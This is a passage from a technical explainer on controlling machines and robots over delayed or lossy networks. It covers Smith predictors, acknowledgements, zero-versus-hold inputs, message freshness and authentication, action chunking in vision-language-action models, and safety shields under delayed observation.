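Some controllers predict the machine's present state from an action buffer, the list of commands they have already sent. They usually assume that the machine carried out every command. If some never arrived, the prediction is wrong and so is the next command. Reports from the machine can correct the prediction. Until a report arrives, the safe choice is to allow for a range of possible states, because any unconfirmed command may have failed.

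### Five commands, two of them lost

Suppose a vehicle is already moving at 1 m/s. The controller sends five more commands of 1 m/s, each meant to last 100 ms, and two of them never arrive. If the vehicle stops whenever a command is missing, it moves 0.3 m in that half second. If it holds its last command instead, it moves 0.5 m. (This ignores the time the vehicle needs to change speed.)

The action buffer predicts 0.5 m. That is correct for the vehicle that holds its last command, but only because all five commands were the same. If the controller sends three commands of 1 m/s and then two commands to stop, and both stop commands go missing, the prediction fails for the other vehicle design:

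| Commands sent | Predicted distance | Vehicle that stops on loss | Vehicle that holds on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1 m/s, any two lost | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Three of 1 m/s and two of 0, last two lost | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |

The bottom right case is the dangerous one because the vehicle is 0.2 m farther along than predicted and still moving. Even a controller that knows how the vehicle reacts to a loss can't work out the distance unless it also knows which commands arrived.

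### The Smith predictor

Control engineers have predicted the effects of their own commands since 1957, when Otto Smith published the method now called the Smith predictor. According to the review *Control of dead-time process*, it is still the most widely used way to compensate for dead time in systems with one input and one output. The controller runs a model of the machine alongside the real one and sends both the same commands. Hajdu and Insperger (2014), in *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties*, write the method as

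u(t) = K · ( x(t − τ) + m(t) − m(t − τ′) )

Here u is the command, x(t − τ) is the measurement from τ seconds ago, m is the state of the model, and τ′ is the delay the controller assumes. The difference m(t) − m(t − τ′) is how far the model's state moved during the assumed delay, so the bracket contains the old measurement plus the movement that the commands should have caused since. K turns this estimate into a command.

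The earlier robot arm starts 10 cm from its target and overshoots by 5 cm when its measurements are 200 ms old. After 100 ms, the measurement is still 10 cm, but the distance in the model has fallen from 10 cm to 6.1 cm. The estimate is therefore 10 + 6.1 − 10 = 6.1 cm, which is correct, and the arm slows down in time.

If none of those commands reached the arm, the estimate is still 6.1 cm while the arm remains 10 cm away. On this arm, the error from a lost command disappears after 200 ms, once the command is too old to affect the difference between the two model values. On a machine that swings, the error can last much longer, because one lost command leaves the model swinging differently from the machine, and Smith's original method never resets the model to a measurement. Hajdu and Insperger describe a later variant that restarts the prediction from each new measurement and recalculates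 only the period of the delay.

#### When the assumed delay is wrong

The predictor can also fail when every command arrives. Grimholt and Skogestad (2018), in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, analysed a process whose time constant equals its delay, with a predictor tuned for a fast response. If the assumed delay is 100 ms, their results translate as follows:

| Real delay | Behaviour |
|---|---|
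| Below 34 ms | Stable |
| 34 to 55 ms | Unstable |
| 55 to 148 ms | Stable |
| 148 to 185 ms | Unstable |
| 185 to 238 ms | Stable |
| Above 238 ms | Unstable |

An engineer who tests this controller only at 100 ms and 200 ms would find it stable both times and could miss the failure at 170 ms. When the delay is shorter than expected, the controller counts some movement twice. If the arm has just moved 4 cm and a new measurement already includes that movement, the predictor subtracts the same 4 cm again.

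A conventional PID controller, which responds to the error, its sum over time and its rate of change, becomes unstable only when the delay is longer than expected. Grimholt and Skogestad also found that a PID controller usually performed better than a Smith predictor of equal robustness, and recommend forgetting the predictor. Machado, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reply in *Porque Não Deveríamos Esquecer o Preditor de Smith?* ("Why should we not forget the Smith predictor?") that a simplified version performs at least as well as PID control. Gentler tuning also makes the original predictor less sensitive to delay errors, but slows its corrections.

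#### When the model is wrong

Hajdu and Insperger calculated how small errors in the model of the machine affect stability. For a frictionless mass on a spring, overestimating the spring's stiffness by any amount makes most previously stable controllers unstable, leaving only those that make very weak corrections. A slight underestimate does not have this effect. With a little damping, the machine tolerates small errors, but the range of stable controllers shrinks sharply as the overestimate grows from 10% to 12%.

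A learned predictor can make the same kind of error, though it has no stiffness setting to check. If every command arrived during training, the network learned how the machine responds to applied actions, so its predictions will be wrong when its input includes commands that were lost.

### What an acknowledgement changes

Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues (2007), in *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, worked out how much a controller gains from knowing which commands arrived. They study linear machines, on which doubling a command doubles its effect. For a machine with a single state x, their model is

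x_(k+1) = A · x_k + r_k · B · u_k + noise

A describes how the state changes without control, and B describes how a command u changes it. The value r_k is 1 if command k arrives and 0 if it doesn't. For the vehicle that stops on loss, x is its position, A is 1 and B is 0.1 s, so each 1 m/s command that arrives moves the vehicle 0.1 m.

With acknowledgements, the controller knows r_k and adds either the full effect of the command or nothing. Without them, it can only add the average effect, p · B · u_k, where p is the probability that a command arrives. The variance V of its estimate, a measure of the uncertainty, then grows by an extra term:

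With acknowledgements: V_(k+1) = A² · V_k + Q

Without: V_(k+1) = A² · V_k + Q + p · (1 − p) · (B · u_k)²

Q is the variance of the noise. If 60% of commands arrive, the five commands move the vehicle 0.3 m on average, and the extra term contributes a standard deviation of 11 cm. At 2 m/s, that standard deviation doubles to 22 cm. Larger unconfirmed commands therefore make the controller's estimate of the vehicle's position less certain.

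With acknowledgements, engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately, and the best command is a fixed multiple of the estimated state. Without them, the size of each command affects how accurate the next estimate will be, so the controller has to take that into account. Schenato and colleagues prove that the best command is then generally a nonlinear function of the estimate, with no explicit formula. The exception is a machine whose sensors measure its whole state without noise, because each measurement that arrives gives the exact state regardless of what happened to earlier commands.

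#### How many messages have to arrive

Suppose an error grows by 10% per step when nobody corrects it, so A is 1.1. A command that arrives can at best remove the whole error. If it doesn't arrive, the squared error grows by a factor of 1.21. The average squared error stays bounded only if

1.21 · (1 − p) < 1

so more than 17% of the commands have to arrive. With acknowledgements, the same minimum applies separately to the measurements. Without them, the two requirements depend on each other. If q is the probability that a measurement arrives and the measurements are exact, the condition becomes

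1.21 · (p + q − 2pq) < p + q − pq

If both links are equally reliable, each has to deliver about 30% of its messages.

Acknowledgements make less difference at moderate loss rates. Schenato and colleagues calculated how well controllers would balance a two-part robot arm upright using a motor at only one joint, and those with and without acknowledgements did about equally well. Moving the controller next to the motor improved performance more reliably. Commands then no longer cross the network, so there is no doubt about which ones were delivered, but measurements still have to cross it.

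These calculations assume that losses are independent with known probabilities, and that acknowledgements always arrive within the same step. On a real network, an acknowledgement can also be lost, so its absence doesn't prove that the command was lost. Purves and Liò (2026) point out in *CALF* that no similar guarantees exist for deep neural network policies.

### Stop or keep going when a command is missing?

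When a command is missing, a simple actuator can set its input to zero or hold the previous one. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, shows that the better choice depends on how the controller behaves. The argument for holding is that the next command is usually similar to the last.

Suppose an error x grows by 20% per step and the controller adds a correction u:

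x_(k+1) = 1.2 · x_k + u_k

If the error is 10, a correction of −12 removes it. If the next command is lost, an actuator that switches to zero leaves the error at 0. An actuator that holds its last command applies −12 again, which makes the error −12, and a second lost command makes it −26.4.

A controller designed for holding has to make weaker corrections to avoid this. When half the commands are lost and strong commands carry no penalty, Schenato's formulas give a best correction of 1.2 times the error for zeroing and 0.375 times for holding. Starting from an error of 1, the expected sum of squared errors is 3.6 with zeroing and 8.2 with holding. Both methods fail at the same loss rate, about 69%.

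Holding the previous command can work better when strong commands are undesirable, for instance because they use a lot of energy. The best commands are then small and change slowly, so the previous one is a good substitute for a missing one. This advantage disappears as the loss rate approaches the 69% limit, because holding an old command through a long gap again causes overshoot.

Engineers usually measure commands relative to an operating point, so zero in these equations does not necessarily mean switching the motor off. For a hovering drone, zero could mean the thrust that keeps it in the air.

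#### Train with the same rule

A policy should be trained in a simulator that responds to missing commands as the real machine does. If the simulated vehicle stops when a command is lost but the real one keeps going, the policy learns the wrong consequences. *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) includes losses of both measurements and commands, with a separate arrival probability for each.

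Purves and Liò built a framework that inserts delay, jitter and loss between a policy and its simulated task. Their model of normal Wi-Fi delays messages by 30 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 10 ms, and loses 2% of them. They trained policies to balance a pole on a cart and to move through a small grid world. They tested the policies by running the task on a Raspberry Pi and the policy on a desktop computer, with a real network connecting the two.

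Policies trained without network effects lost 40 to 80% of their performance on realistic networks. Training with these effects cut the loss to about a quarter on the pole task and a third in the grid world. Jitter and lost messages did more harm than a constant delay. The tests used a real network but a simulated pole, so they don't show how a physical machine would respond.

### Rejecting commands that are too old

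A late command can be worse than a missing one if the machine carries it out as though it were current. A sequence number, which increases by one with every message, lets the machine detect gaps and reject a command that arrives after a newer one. *Stabilization of Networked Control Systems With a Logic ZOH* (Xiong and Lam, 2009) studies an actuator that holds the value of the newest command packet until a newer one arrives.

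Sequence numbers show the order of the commands but not their age. If every message is half a second late, the messages still arrive in order and the machine accepts them. Detecting the delay requires a timestamp, which should record when the sensor took the measurement, because a command that left the computer 5 ms ago may be based on a camera image that is 200 ms old.

*Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023) uses timestamps of this kind on a small self-driving car controlled over congested Wi-Fi. Every command carries the timestamp of the observation it was based on, so the car can calculate the age of the information it is acting on. The age rises by one step each time a command fails to arrive, so information that is two steps old becomes four steps old after two missing commands. A command based on a newer observation lowers the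 age again.

The machine can then apply a freshness limit and reject any command whose information is too old. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, a tolerable position error of 1.5 m gives a limit of 100 ms. The machine must check the limit while it follows a command as well as when the command arrives, because information that was 20 ms old on arrival is 520 ms old half a second later.

Stricter limits reject more usable commands. On the miniature car described earlier, 5% of commands took more than 65.6 ms to travel back from the computer, so a limit of 65.6 ms on that trip alone would turn those commands into losses. They would often be consecutive, because network delays tend to come in runs.

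### Reporting the applied action

The controller's predictions improve if each measurement also includes what the machine did with the commands. In Wikman and colleagues' system, the machine reports which messages it used and which commands it has yet to carry out, and the policy can use this to correct its record of the past. The fate of messages still in transit remains unknown.

For the vehicle that stops when a command is lost, suppose a report shows that two of the first three commands arrived. The vehicle had moved 0.2 m by then, and the last two of the five commands can add up to 0.2 m. Its possible position therefore narrows from between 0 and 0.5 m to between 0.2 and 0.4 m.

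Confirmation that a command was carried out should come from as close to the physical movement as possible. A sensor on the motor's shaft provides better evidence than a network acknowledgement, though it cannot detect wheel slip. If the policy's input includes past actions, the designer should replace each commanded action with the measured one when it becomes available, and train the policy on histories corrected in the same way.

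### Sending a short plan

Each message can also contain several future commands for the machine to follow if the next message doesn't arrive, as in Wikman and colleagues' system. Schenato describes this as an alternative to zeroing and holding that needs more computing power and bandwidth. It suits packet networks because, as Chaillet and Bicchi note, a packet can carry much more control data than a message on a conventional control link, although packets have longer and less predictable delays.

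Suppose the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s and receives a plan to drive at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 m/s for 100 ms each. The next four messages go missing. The vehicle follows the plan, travels 0.2 m and stands still. If the message had contained only the command for 0.8 m/s, a vehicle that holds its last command would have travelled 0.4 m in the same time and still be moving. A vehicle that switches to zero when a message is missing would have stopped abruptly after 0.08 m.

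Plans also make the controller's prediction depend less on which messages arrive. If each new plan continues the previous one, the vehicle does the same thing whether or not it receives the new plan. The uncertainty returns when the controller changes the plan, for instance because a pedestrian appears. The vehicle may then be following either plan, and the old one does not account for the pedestrian. A plan should therefore be short and end in a state that is safe without further messages, such as being stopped on a road where stopping is acceptable.

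Large robot models also send sequences of actions, mainly to keep the robot moving while they compute the next ones.

### Planning for every possible position

Until a measurement arrives, the controller can calculate the largest and smallest effects its unconfirmed commands could have had. After three commands of 1 m/s and two commands to stop, the vehicle that holds on loss could have moved between 0.3 and 0.5 m. The controller should assume 0.5 m when avoiding a wall ahead and 0.3 m when avoiding a vehicle approaching from behind, because no single estimate, including the most likely position, suits both decisions.

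The range of positions the vehicle could be in grows with every unconfirmed command and shrinks when a measurement arrives. A late measurement narrows down only where the vehicle was when the measurement was taken, so the controller has to add the possible effects of all later commands. If the vehicle may also have a weakened motor or slippery wheels, the range must include the positions those conditions could lead to.

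A controller can keep the range small by slowing down while it waits for confirmation. Halving the commanded speed halves the distance that a lost command leaves in doubt. The controller has to start slowing down early, however, because a command to slow down can also be lost. On a poor network, a vehicle that always plans for the worst case may hardly move.

### When someone causes the delay

An attacker can deliberately cause the same problems. Jamming drowns out the radio signal, so messages go missing. An attacker who controls part of the network can hold messages back, or record genuine messages and replay them later.

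The loss probabilities in the theory above don't apply to an attacker, who can choose which messages to block. Losing 10% of messages at random may hardly affect a vehicle, but if the lost 10% includes every command to stop, a vehicle that holds its last command keeps driving. So a policy that tolerates random losses in tests may not tolerate deliberate ones. Purves and Liò did not test their policies under attack.

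Authentication prevents an attacker from forging or altering messages unnoticed. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with its own key. The code must cover the timestamp and the sequence number, or the attacker could attach new ones to an old command. A replayed message still has a valid code, but the machine has already received its sequence number. When the machine restarts, it must remember the last number or agree on a new key; otherwise, it would accept old messages again.

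A freshness limit catches messages that the attacker holds back too long, provided the clock is reliable. If the machine and the controller synchronise their clocks over the same network, an attacker may be able to distort them by delaying the synchronisation messages. The machine can avoid this by timing the whole round trip with its own clock, as in Wikman and colleagues' system, and also authenticating the messages.

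None of these checks detects a delay that stays within the limit. The arm described earlier, with a gain of 5 per second, is stable with a steady delay of 300 ms, but badly timed stalls of 300 ms keep it swinging indefinitely. A freshness limit of 300 ms would allow an attacker to create those stalls. Designers therefore have to base the limit on the most harmful pattern of delays it permits.

Authentication also doesn't help if the attacker has the key or controls the computer that runs the policy, because the harmful commands are then genuine and fresh. No message format can defeat jamming either, because a jammed machine receives nothing to check. It has to reach a safe state using only its own sensors and computer, and whatever actuators still work.

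## How do large robot models act while they are still computing?

Large robot models often take longer to choose an action than the robot has between control steps. They therefore output a sequence of actions at once, so the robot can continue with the old sequence while the model computes a new one. Several methods fit the new sequence to what the robot will be doing when the computation finishes, but most rely on the robot carrying out the old actions exactly as commanded.

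### Pause or carry on

The vision-language-action models mentioned earlier usually receive camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position readings. Many have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, report that π0, a model with 3 billion parameters, needs 46 ms on a fast consumer graphics card just to process its inputs. The robot it controls needs a command every 20 ms.

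Each computation by the model produces an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that the robot can execute while the model computes the next chunk. A chunk of 50 actions lasts one second at 50 steps a second. The robot usually executes only part of a chunk, for instance the first 25 actions, and then switches to a newer one.

In the simplest approach, the robot stops after each chunk of actions and waits for the next. This slows the work and makes the robot's motion differ from the demonstrations the model learned from. According to *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026), such mismatches frequently lead to failures from which the robot can't recover. Pausing also works only if the robot can safely hold still, which it can't do in mid-stride.

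The alternative is to start computing before the old chunk runs out. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example in which each chunk has 12 actions, the robot executes eight of them, and computing a new chunk takes four steps. The model starts from the observation at step 5 and plans actions for steps 5 to 16. Meanwhile, the robot executes actions 5 to 8 of the old chunk. By the time the new chunk arrives, its first four actions are out of date, so the robot skips them and executes actions 9 to 16. If the computation took one step longer, the robot would run out of actions before the following chunk was ready.

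Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists three ways in which this simple method fails:

- **Jumps between chunks.** Suppose the old chunk moves the arm over an obstacle and the new one moves it underneath. Both plans are good, but switching between them midway makes the arm jerk, and averaging them can steer it into the obstacle.
- **Old observations.** In the example, action 9 relies on an observation that is four steps old, and action 16 on one that is 11 steps old. Without the computing delay, the oldest would be seven steps old.
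- **No reaction during a chunk.** If someone moves a cup at step 6, the model has already started computing from the observation at step 5. Its next computation starts at step 13, so the robot first responds to the moved cup at step 17.

### Freezing the next actions

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues introduced, deals mainly with the jumps. It works with models that generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them over several rounds, a technique called flow matching. The method has four steps:

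1. The software forecasts the computing time, using the longest of its recent delays.
2. It freezes the actions from the old chunk that the robot will execute during that time.
3. In each round of refinement, it estimates the finished chunk and shifts it towards the old one where the two overlap. Image software can fill in a missing part of a picture in the same way, so that it matches the visible part.
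4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

A weight determines how strongly each action has to match the old chunk. For a chunk of 16 actions with a delay of four steps, of which the robot executes five before the next computation, the paper's formula gives these weights:

| Actions in the new chunk | Weight of the old chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (frozen) | 1 |
| 5 to 11 (may change) | 0.71, 0.49, 0.32, 0.19, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 |
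| 12 to 16 (old chunk has ended) | 0 |

The middle row is there because matching only the frozen actions doesn't always work. When the delay is short, few actions are frozen, and the new chunk can still change direction right after them. With gradually falling weights, the robot tends to keep to its plan but can correct later actions if the new observation makes that necessary.

#### Six tasks on a physical robot

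The team tested the method on a two-armed robot controlled by a newer model, π0.5. The tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of laundry, and putting dishes in a sink. The 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time. The computing and network delay was about six steps of 20 ms, and the team also tested added delays of 100 and 200 ms.

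Real-time chunking completed the most work per unit of time at every delay, and added delay did not reduce its performance. The robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower as the delay grew. It took longer than real-time chunking even when the pauses were not counted, which suggests that it made more mistakes and had to retry. Real-time chunking also had a large lead in the final score on lighting the candle, the only task that allowed no second attempt.

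Two other methods averaged the actions from overlapping chunks to smooth the motion. With 100 or 200 ms of added delay, both made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop, a separate safety function.

The software can guarantee only that it will send the frozen actions, although Black and colleagues describe them as guaranteed to execute. If a drawer blocks the arm, the new chunk still continues from the old plan, even though the arm is no longer following it. The published algorithm also relies on a good forecast of the delay. If a computation takes longer than any recent one, the robot executes more old actions than the software froze, and the new chunk may not continue smoothly from them.

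#### Learning to continue a chunk

Real-time chunking takes extra computing time, which lengthens the delay it is meant to handle. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) move this work into training. They take a chunk from a recorded demonstration, give the model the first few actions unchanged, and train it to generate the rest. They vary the number of given actions at random so that the model learns to handle different delays.

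On a physical robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the trained version reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 ms. Its success and speed were about the same as the original method's, and both methods were faster than pausing to compute. In simulation, the trained version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more, and its lead grew with the delay.

The designer has to choose the range of delays in advance. The model for the physical robot was trained with delays of up to ten steps, or 200 ms. Training also reinforces the assumption that frozen actions succeed, because the data contains no examples of what to do next if the preceding movements never happened.

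### Predicting where the robot will be

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tells the model where the robot is predicted to be when the new chunk starts. If a gripper is at 10 cm and the old chunk still contains two movements of 1 cm each, the model receives a position of 12 cm. The Smith predictor described earlier similarly adds expected movement to an old measurement. If the actions are target positions rather than movements, VLASH uses the last target as the predicted position.

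The image still shows the gripper at 10 cm. Tang and colleagues found that existing models make little use of the position reading, so supplying a better one isn't enough. They therefore train the model on the same image paired with several later positions and the actions that followed each. Because the image stays the same while the correct actions differ, the model has to learn to use the position.

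With VLASH, a physical robot playing table tennis against a person returned 11 of 20 serves. It returned none when the same model ran with pauses, simple switching or real-time chunking. In a game that requires hitting targets as they light up, the robot averaged 28.8 hits per round with VLASH, 11.0 with real-time chunking and 3.2 with pauses.

VLASH assumes that the old actions will have their intended effect. When a gripper closes on a cup, for instance, its fingers stop before they reach the commanded position, but VLASH predicts that they get there. It also doesn't predict changes in the surroundings. *EagleVLA* (2026) points out that this makes the predicted position less useful as the delay grows.

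#### Reaction time

Tang and colleagues report that VLASH reacts up to 11.8 times faster than a robot that pauses. Most of this improvement comes from computing new chunks more often. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, derive the reaction time from two quantities: the computing time L and the time D that the robot spends executing each chunk. If an event can happen at any moment, the average reaction time is

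1.5 · L + 0.5 · D for a robot that pauses

L + 0.5 · D for a robot that computes while it moves

On one graphics card, Tang and colleagues measured a computing time of 32.3 ms. With these formulas, the reaction times are:

| Robot | Time per chunk | Average reaction | Slowest reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses to compute | 500 ms | 298 ms | 565 ms |
| Computes while moving | 500 ms | 282 ms | 532 ms |
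| Computes while moving, restarts immediately | 32 ms | 48 ms | 65 ms |

Computing during movement saves only 16 ms on average if the chunks stay the same length. Its main benefit is that the robot can switch chunks far more often without stopping each time.

Lu and colleagues reduce the reaction time further by sending the first action before the rest of the chunk is finished. They found that the first few actions settle after fewer rounds of refinement than later ones, probably because the current observation leaves less doubt about them. Their method finishes the first action in one round instead of ten, and the robot begins to move while the model refines the others.

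### Correcting every action

*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) presents A2C2, a method that adds a small network to correct each planned action just before the robot executes it. The large model is left unchanged. At every control step, the small network receives the latest observation, the planned action and its place in the chunk, and outputs a correction that the software adds to the action.

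To train the small network, the team runs the large model on recorded demonstrations. The small network learns the difference between the action the large model planned and the one in the demonstration.

In simulated tabletop tasks with a delay of ten steps, A2C2 raised success from about 65% to 84%. Even without any computing delay, it raised success from 72% to 82% when the robot executed 50 actions before replanning, because the large model alone does not use new observations during those 50 steps.

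If the arm lags behind its plan, the next observation shows the lag and A2C2's small network can respond, so the method doesn't depend on earlier actions having worked. But the network learned from demonstrations on a working robot, so it may not have learned a useful correction for a jammed joint. CAPABLE, described earlier, trains its correction with locked joints to handle such failures.

The network also has to finish within a control step and receive a recent observation. It cannot remove the delay in the sensors themselves.

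### Comparing the four methods

The papers above use different models, tasks and software, so their results are hard to compare. In May 2026, Agouzoul published tests of all four methods in shared software. Earlier tests had mostly stopped at a delay of four steps, which is 80 ms at 50 steps a second. Agouzoul used published estimates for π0 to work out what delays a real installation might have:

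| Where the model runs | Delay | Whole control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentre chip beside the robot | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Consumer graphics card beside the robot | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Chip on board the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Datacentre chip over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Datacentre chip over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Datacentre chip over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Fast cloud over a wired connection | 23.4 ms | 1 |
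| Slow cloud over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

These estimates assume very efficient software. The estimate of 31.1 ms for a consumer card is less than the 46 ms that Black, Galliker and Levine report on the same card for processing the inputs alone. Agouzoul measured 405 ms per chunk, or 20 control steps, for SmolVLA, a much smaller model, on an older card, so the delay can be long even when the network is good.

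#### Two simulators, two rankings

The first tests used Kinetix, a two-dimensional simulator with tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. A2C2 did best at nearly all delays. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, it solved more than 90% of the tasks, while simple switching solved fewer than 40%. With chunks of 30 actions, VLASH and the trained version of real-time chunking were the next best. The original version of real-time chunking was barely better than simple switching at long delays.

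The second set used LIBERO, which simulates a robot arm handling objects on a table, with SmolVLA as the large model. The approximate success rates were:

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple switching | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Trained version, delays up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| Trained version, delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
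| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The original version of real-time chunking performed best without delay but was one of the worst methods at a delay of 20 steps. The trained version's performance also fell sharply, though it had hardly dropped on Kinetix. A2C2 performed best at delays of four steps or more.

VLASH's stable result on LIBERO is an upper limit on what it could achieve there. LIBERO's actions and position readings use different quantities, so the software can't simply add them up to predict the robot's future position. Agouzoul followed the original LIBERO code and gave the model the true future position, which a real robot could not know. The same shortcut made little difference on Kinetix, but Agouzoul doesn't consider that conclusive for LIBERO.

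Agouzoul also suggests that LIBERO's longer chunks, with 50 actions, put the two versions of real-time chunking at a disadvantage because a larger share of each chunk is frozen. This is doubtful, since 20 frozen actions make up 40% of a chunk of 50, whereas the longest delay on Kinetix froze half of a chunk of 30.

The way the LIBERO tests simulated delay may explain more, at least for simple switching. According to Agouzoul's description, the model received an old observation and the robot executed the resulting chunk from its first action, without skipping the outdated ones. In *FutureRTC*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared starting from the first action with skipping the outdated ones, using the same model and a delay of 20 steps. Success was 0.7% when the robot started from the first action and 56.2% when it skipped the first 20. Their robot executed 25 actions per chunk instead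 of 50, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the fall from 61% to 10–12% probably overstates how much delay harms a robot that skips outdated actions.

No method was best in every setting, and some had drawbacks that the success rates don't show. Real-time chunking increased SmolVLA's computing time by 16%, while the trained version didn't increase it. A2C2's small network took about 7 ms per action, which fits into a 20 ms control step if the chip isn't already computing the next chunk. Training VLASH for delays of up to 15 steps instead of four helped at long delays on Kinetix, but reduced success at short ones by almost ten percentage points.

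All these tests used a constant delay in simulation. Real delays vary with the network and the computer's load, so the robot may need to freeze a different number of actions each time.

### Committed does not mean carried out

Jiang and colleagues start from the same prediction as VLASH but point out that a robot's actual motion always differs somewhat from its commanded motion. These differences add up over the delay, so their method, FutureRTC, uses a small network to correct the predicted position. If a gripper usually lags 3 mm behind its commands, the network can learn to change a prediction of 12 cm to 11.7 cm.

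A second network predicts what the camera will show when the new chunk starts. It works on the model's internal description of the image rather than generating a full picture. It shifts the parts that the arm's planned movement will displace and fills in what that movement will uncover. The large model stays unchanged and receives the predicted position and image as though they were current.

To find out which input matters more, the team gave the models true future inputs in LIBERO, with a delay of 20 steps. The robot executed each chunk from its first action:

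| Image | Position | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Old | True | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| True | Old | 95.8% | 16.4% |
| True | True | 96.6% | 77.6% |
| Predicted by FutureRTC | Predicted by FutureRTC | 88.5% | 69.4% |

Giving π0.5 a current image restored almost all of the lost performance, while giving it only a current position restored none. SmolVLA needed both. These results support Tang and colleagues' observation that models make little use of the position reading unless training forces them to. A method can therefore predict the robot's position perfectly and still fail because the image is old.

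Jiang and colleagues also tested FutureRTC on a physical two-armed robot that stacked plates, folded a towel and hung up cups. The total delay was about 170 ms, and they added another 150 ms in some trials. With 20 trials per task, FutureRTC had a higher success rate than simple switching, real-time chunking and VLASH in all three tasks.

Of these methods, the position correction most explicitly accounts for a robot not moving as commanded, but it covers only the usual difference. Its network receives the predicted position and the length of the delay, but nothing about how the robot has responded recently. Suppose two grippers are both at 10 cm and have the same commands pending, but one has just jammed. FutureRTC predicts 11.7 cm for both. The predicted image then also shows the jammed gripper in the wrong place, so the predicted position and image are consistent with each other but not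 with the real robot.

The error doesn't grow from chunk to chunk, because each prediction starts from a new measurement. But while the gripper stays jammed, every new chunk starts from a position the gripper hasn't reached. The demonstrations used to train the correction came from a working robot, and the physical trials did not include jammed joints or lost commands. Black, Galliker and Levine added random noise to the actions in their Kinetix tests, but that noise varies from step to step, while a jammed joint causes an error in the same direction every time.

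A robot could detect this problem when a new chunk arrives by comparing its actual position, measured by its joint sensors, with the predicted one. If the difference (the residual described earlier) is large, the robot could discard the chunk and pause. Some recent methods run similar checks while a chunk is being carried out. Wu and colleagues describe CheckVLA, which predicts how the observations should change as the robot moves and repairs the remaining actions if the real observations differ too much. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) also monitors the movement and intervenes only when it drifts off course.

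These checks need a threshold, with the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms as any other detector. They compare the robot with its plan, so they can't detect an unsafe plan. If the old chunk moves the arm towards a person's hand and the arm follows it perfectly, the difference is zero.

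## Can safety be guaranteed when information arrives late?

Safety can be guaranteed, but only under assumptions that a real machine may violate. A shield is a separate program that checks each of the policy's commands against a model of the machine and its surroundings, and replaces any command that could lead to an accident. When measurements arrive late, the shield has to check the command against every situation the machine could now be in. Designers can prove that this keeps the machine safe if the delay stays within a known limit, the model covers everything that can happen, and the actuators respond as expected.

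### A game against the worst case

Designers can compute a shield by solving a game between two players. One player chooses the machine's commands, and the other controls everything else, such as other cars and pedestrians, and tries to cause an accident. The calculation first marks all accident states as forbidden. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the second player can force the machine into a forbidden state, until there are none left to add. In each remaining state, the machine has at least one command that keeps it out of the forbidden states, however the other player moves. The shield allows all such commands and replaces the rest. Designers run this calculation in advance, so the shield only has to look up the result while the machine is running.

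Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, apply the method to a car that decides every 0.5 s whether to brake, coast or accelerate. In their model, the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s². A car with speed v that brakes at a rate a needs this distance to stop:

v² / (2a)

At 10 m/s, the car needs 100 / 4 = 25 m to stop. If a wall is 32 m ahead, the shield lets the car coast for one more step, because the car would travel 5 m and still have 27 m in which to stop. But the shield doesn't let it accelerate, because the car would travel 5.25 m, reach 11 m/s and then need another 30.25 m to stop, for a total of 35.5 m.

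### Safe in every possible state

Now suppose the car has already queued a command to accelerate for the next 0.5 s when the wall comes into view. The shield can't take this command back, so the car needs 35.5 m even if the shield orders it to brake immediately afterwards. The distance depends on what is in the queue:

| Commands already queued | Distance needed to stop from 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 25 m |
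| One step of braking | 25 m |
| One step of coasting | 30 m |
| One step of acceleration | 35.5 m |
| Three steps of acceleration | 59.5 m |

A shield for delayed information therefore uses the last known state and the queued commands, which together form the augmented state described earlier. From these it works out every state that is now possible. The car's own movement follows from its commands, but other road users may have done several things since the last measurement. If another car was travelling at 10 m/s, the possibilities are:

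| Age of the measurement | Distance the other car has travelled | Its speed now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.75 to 5.25 m | 9 to 11 m/s |
| 1 s | 9 to 11 m | 8 to 12 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 12.75 to 17.25 m | 7 to 13 m/s |

The shield allows a command only if it is safe for the whole range of possible positions, and that range grows with the square of the delay.

Sometimes no command is safe in every situation that the delayed information allows. Suppose a robot has no time to stop, and an approaching cyclist could by now be on its left or its right. Swerving to either side causes a collision if the cyclist is there. By then a shield cannot help, so the calculation also has to rule out the earlier states that lead to this situation.

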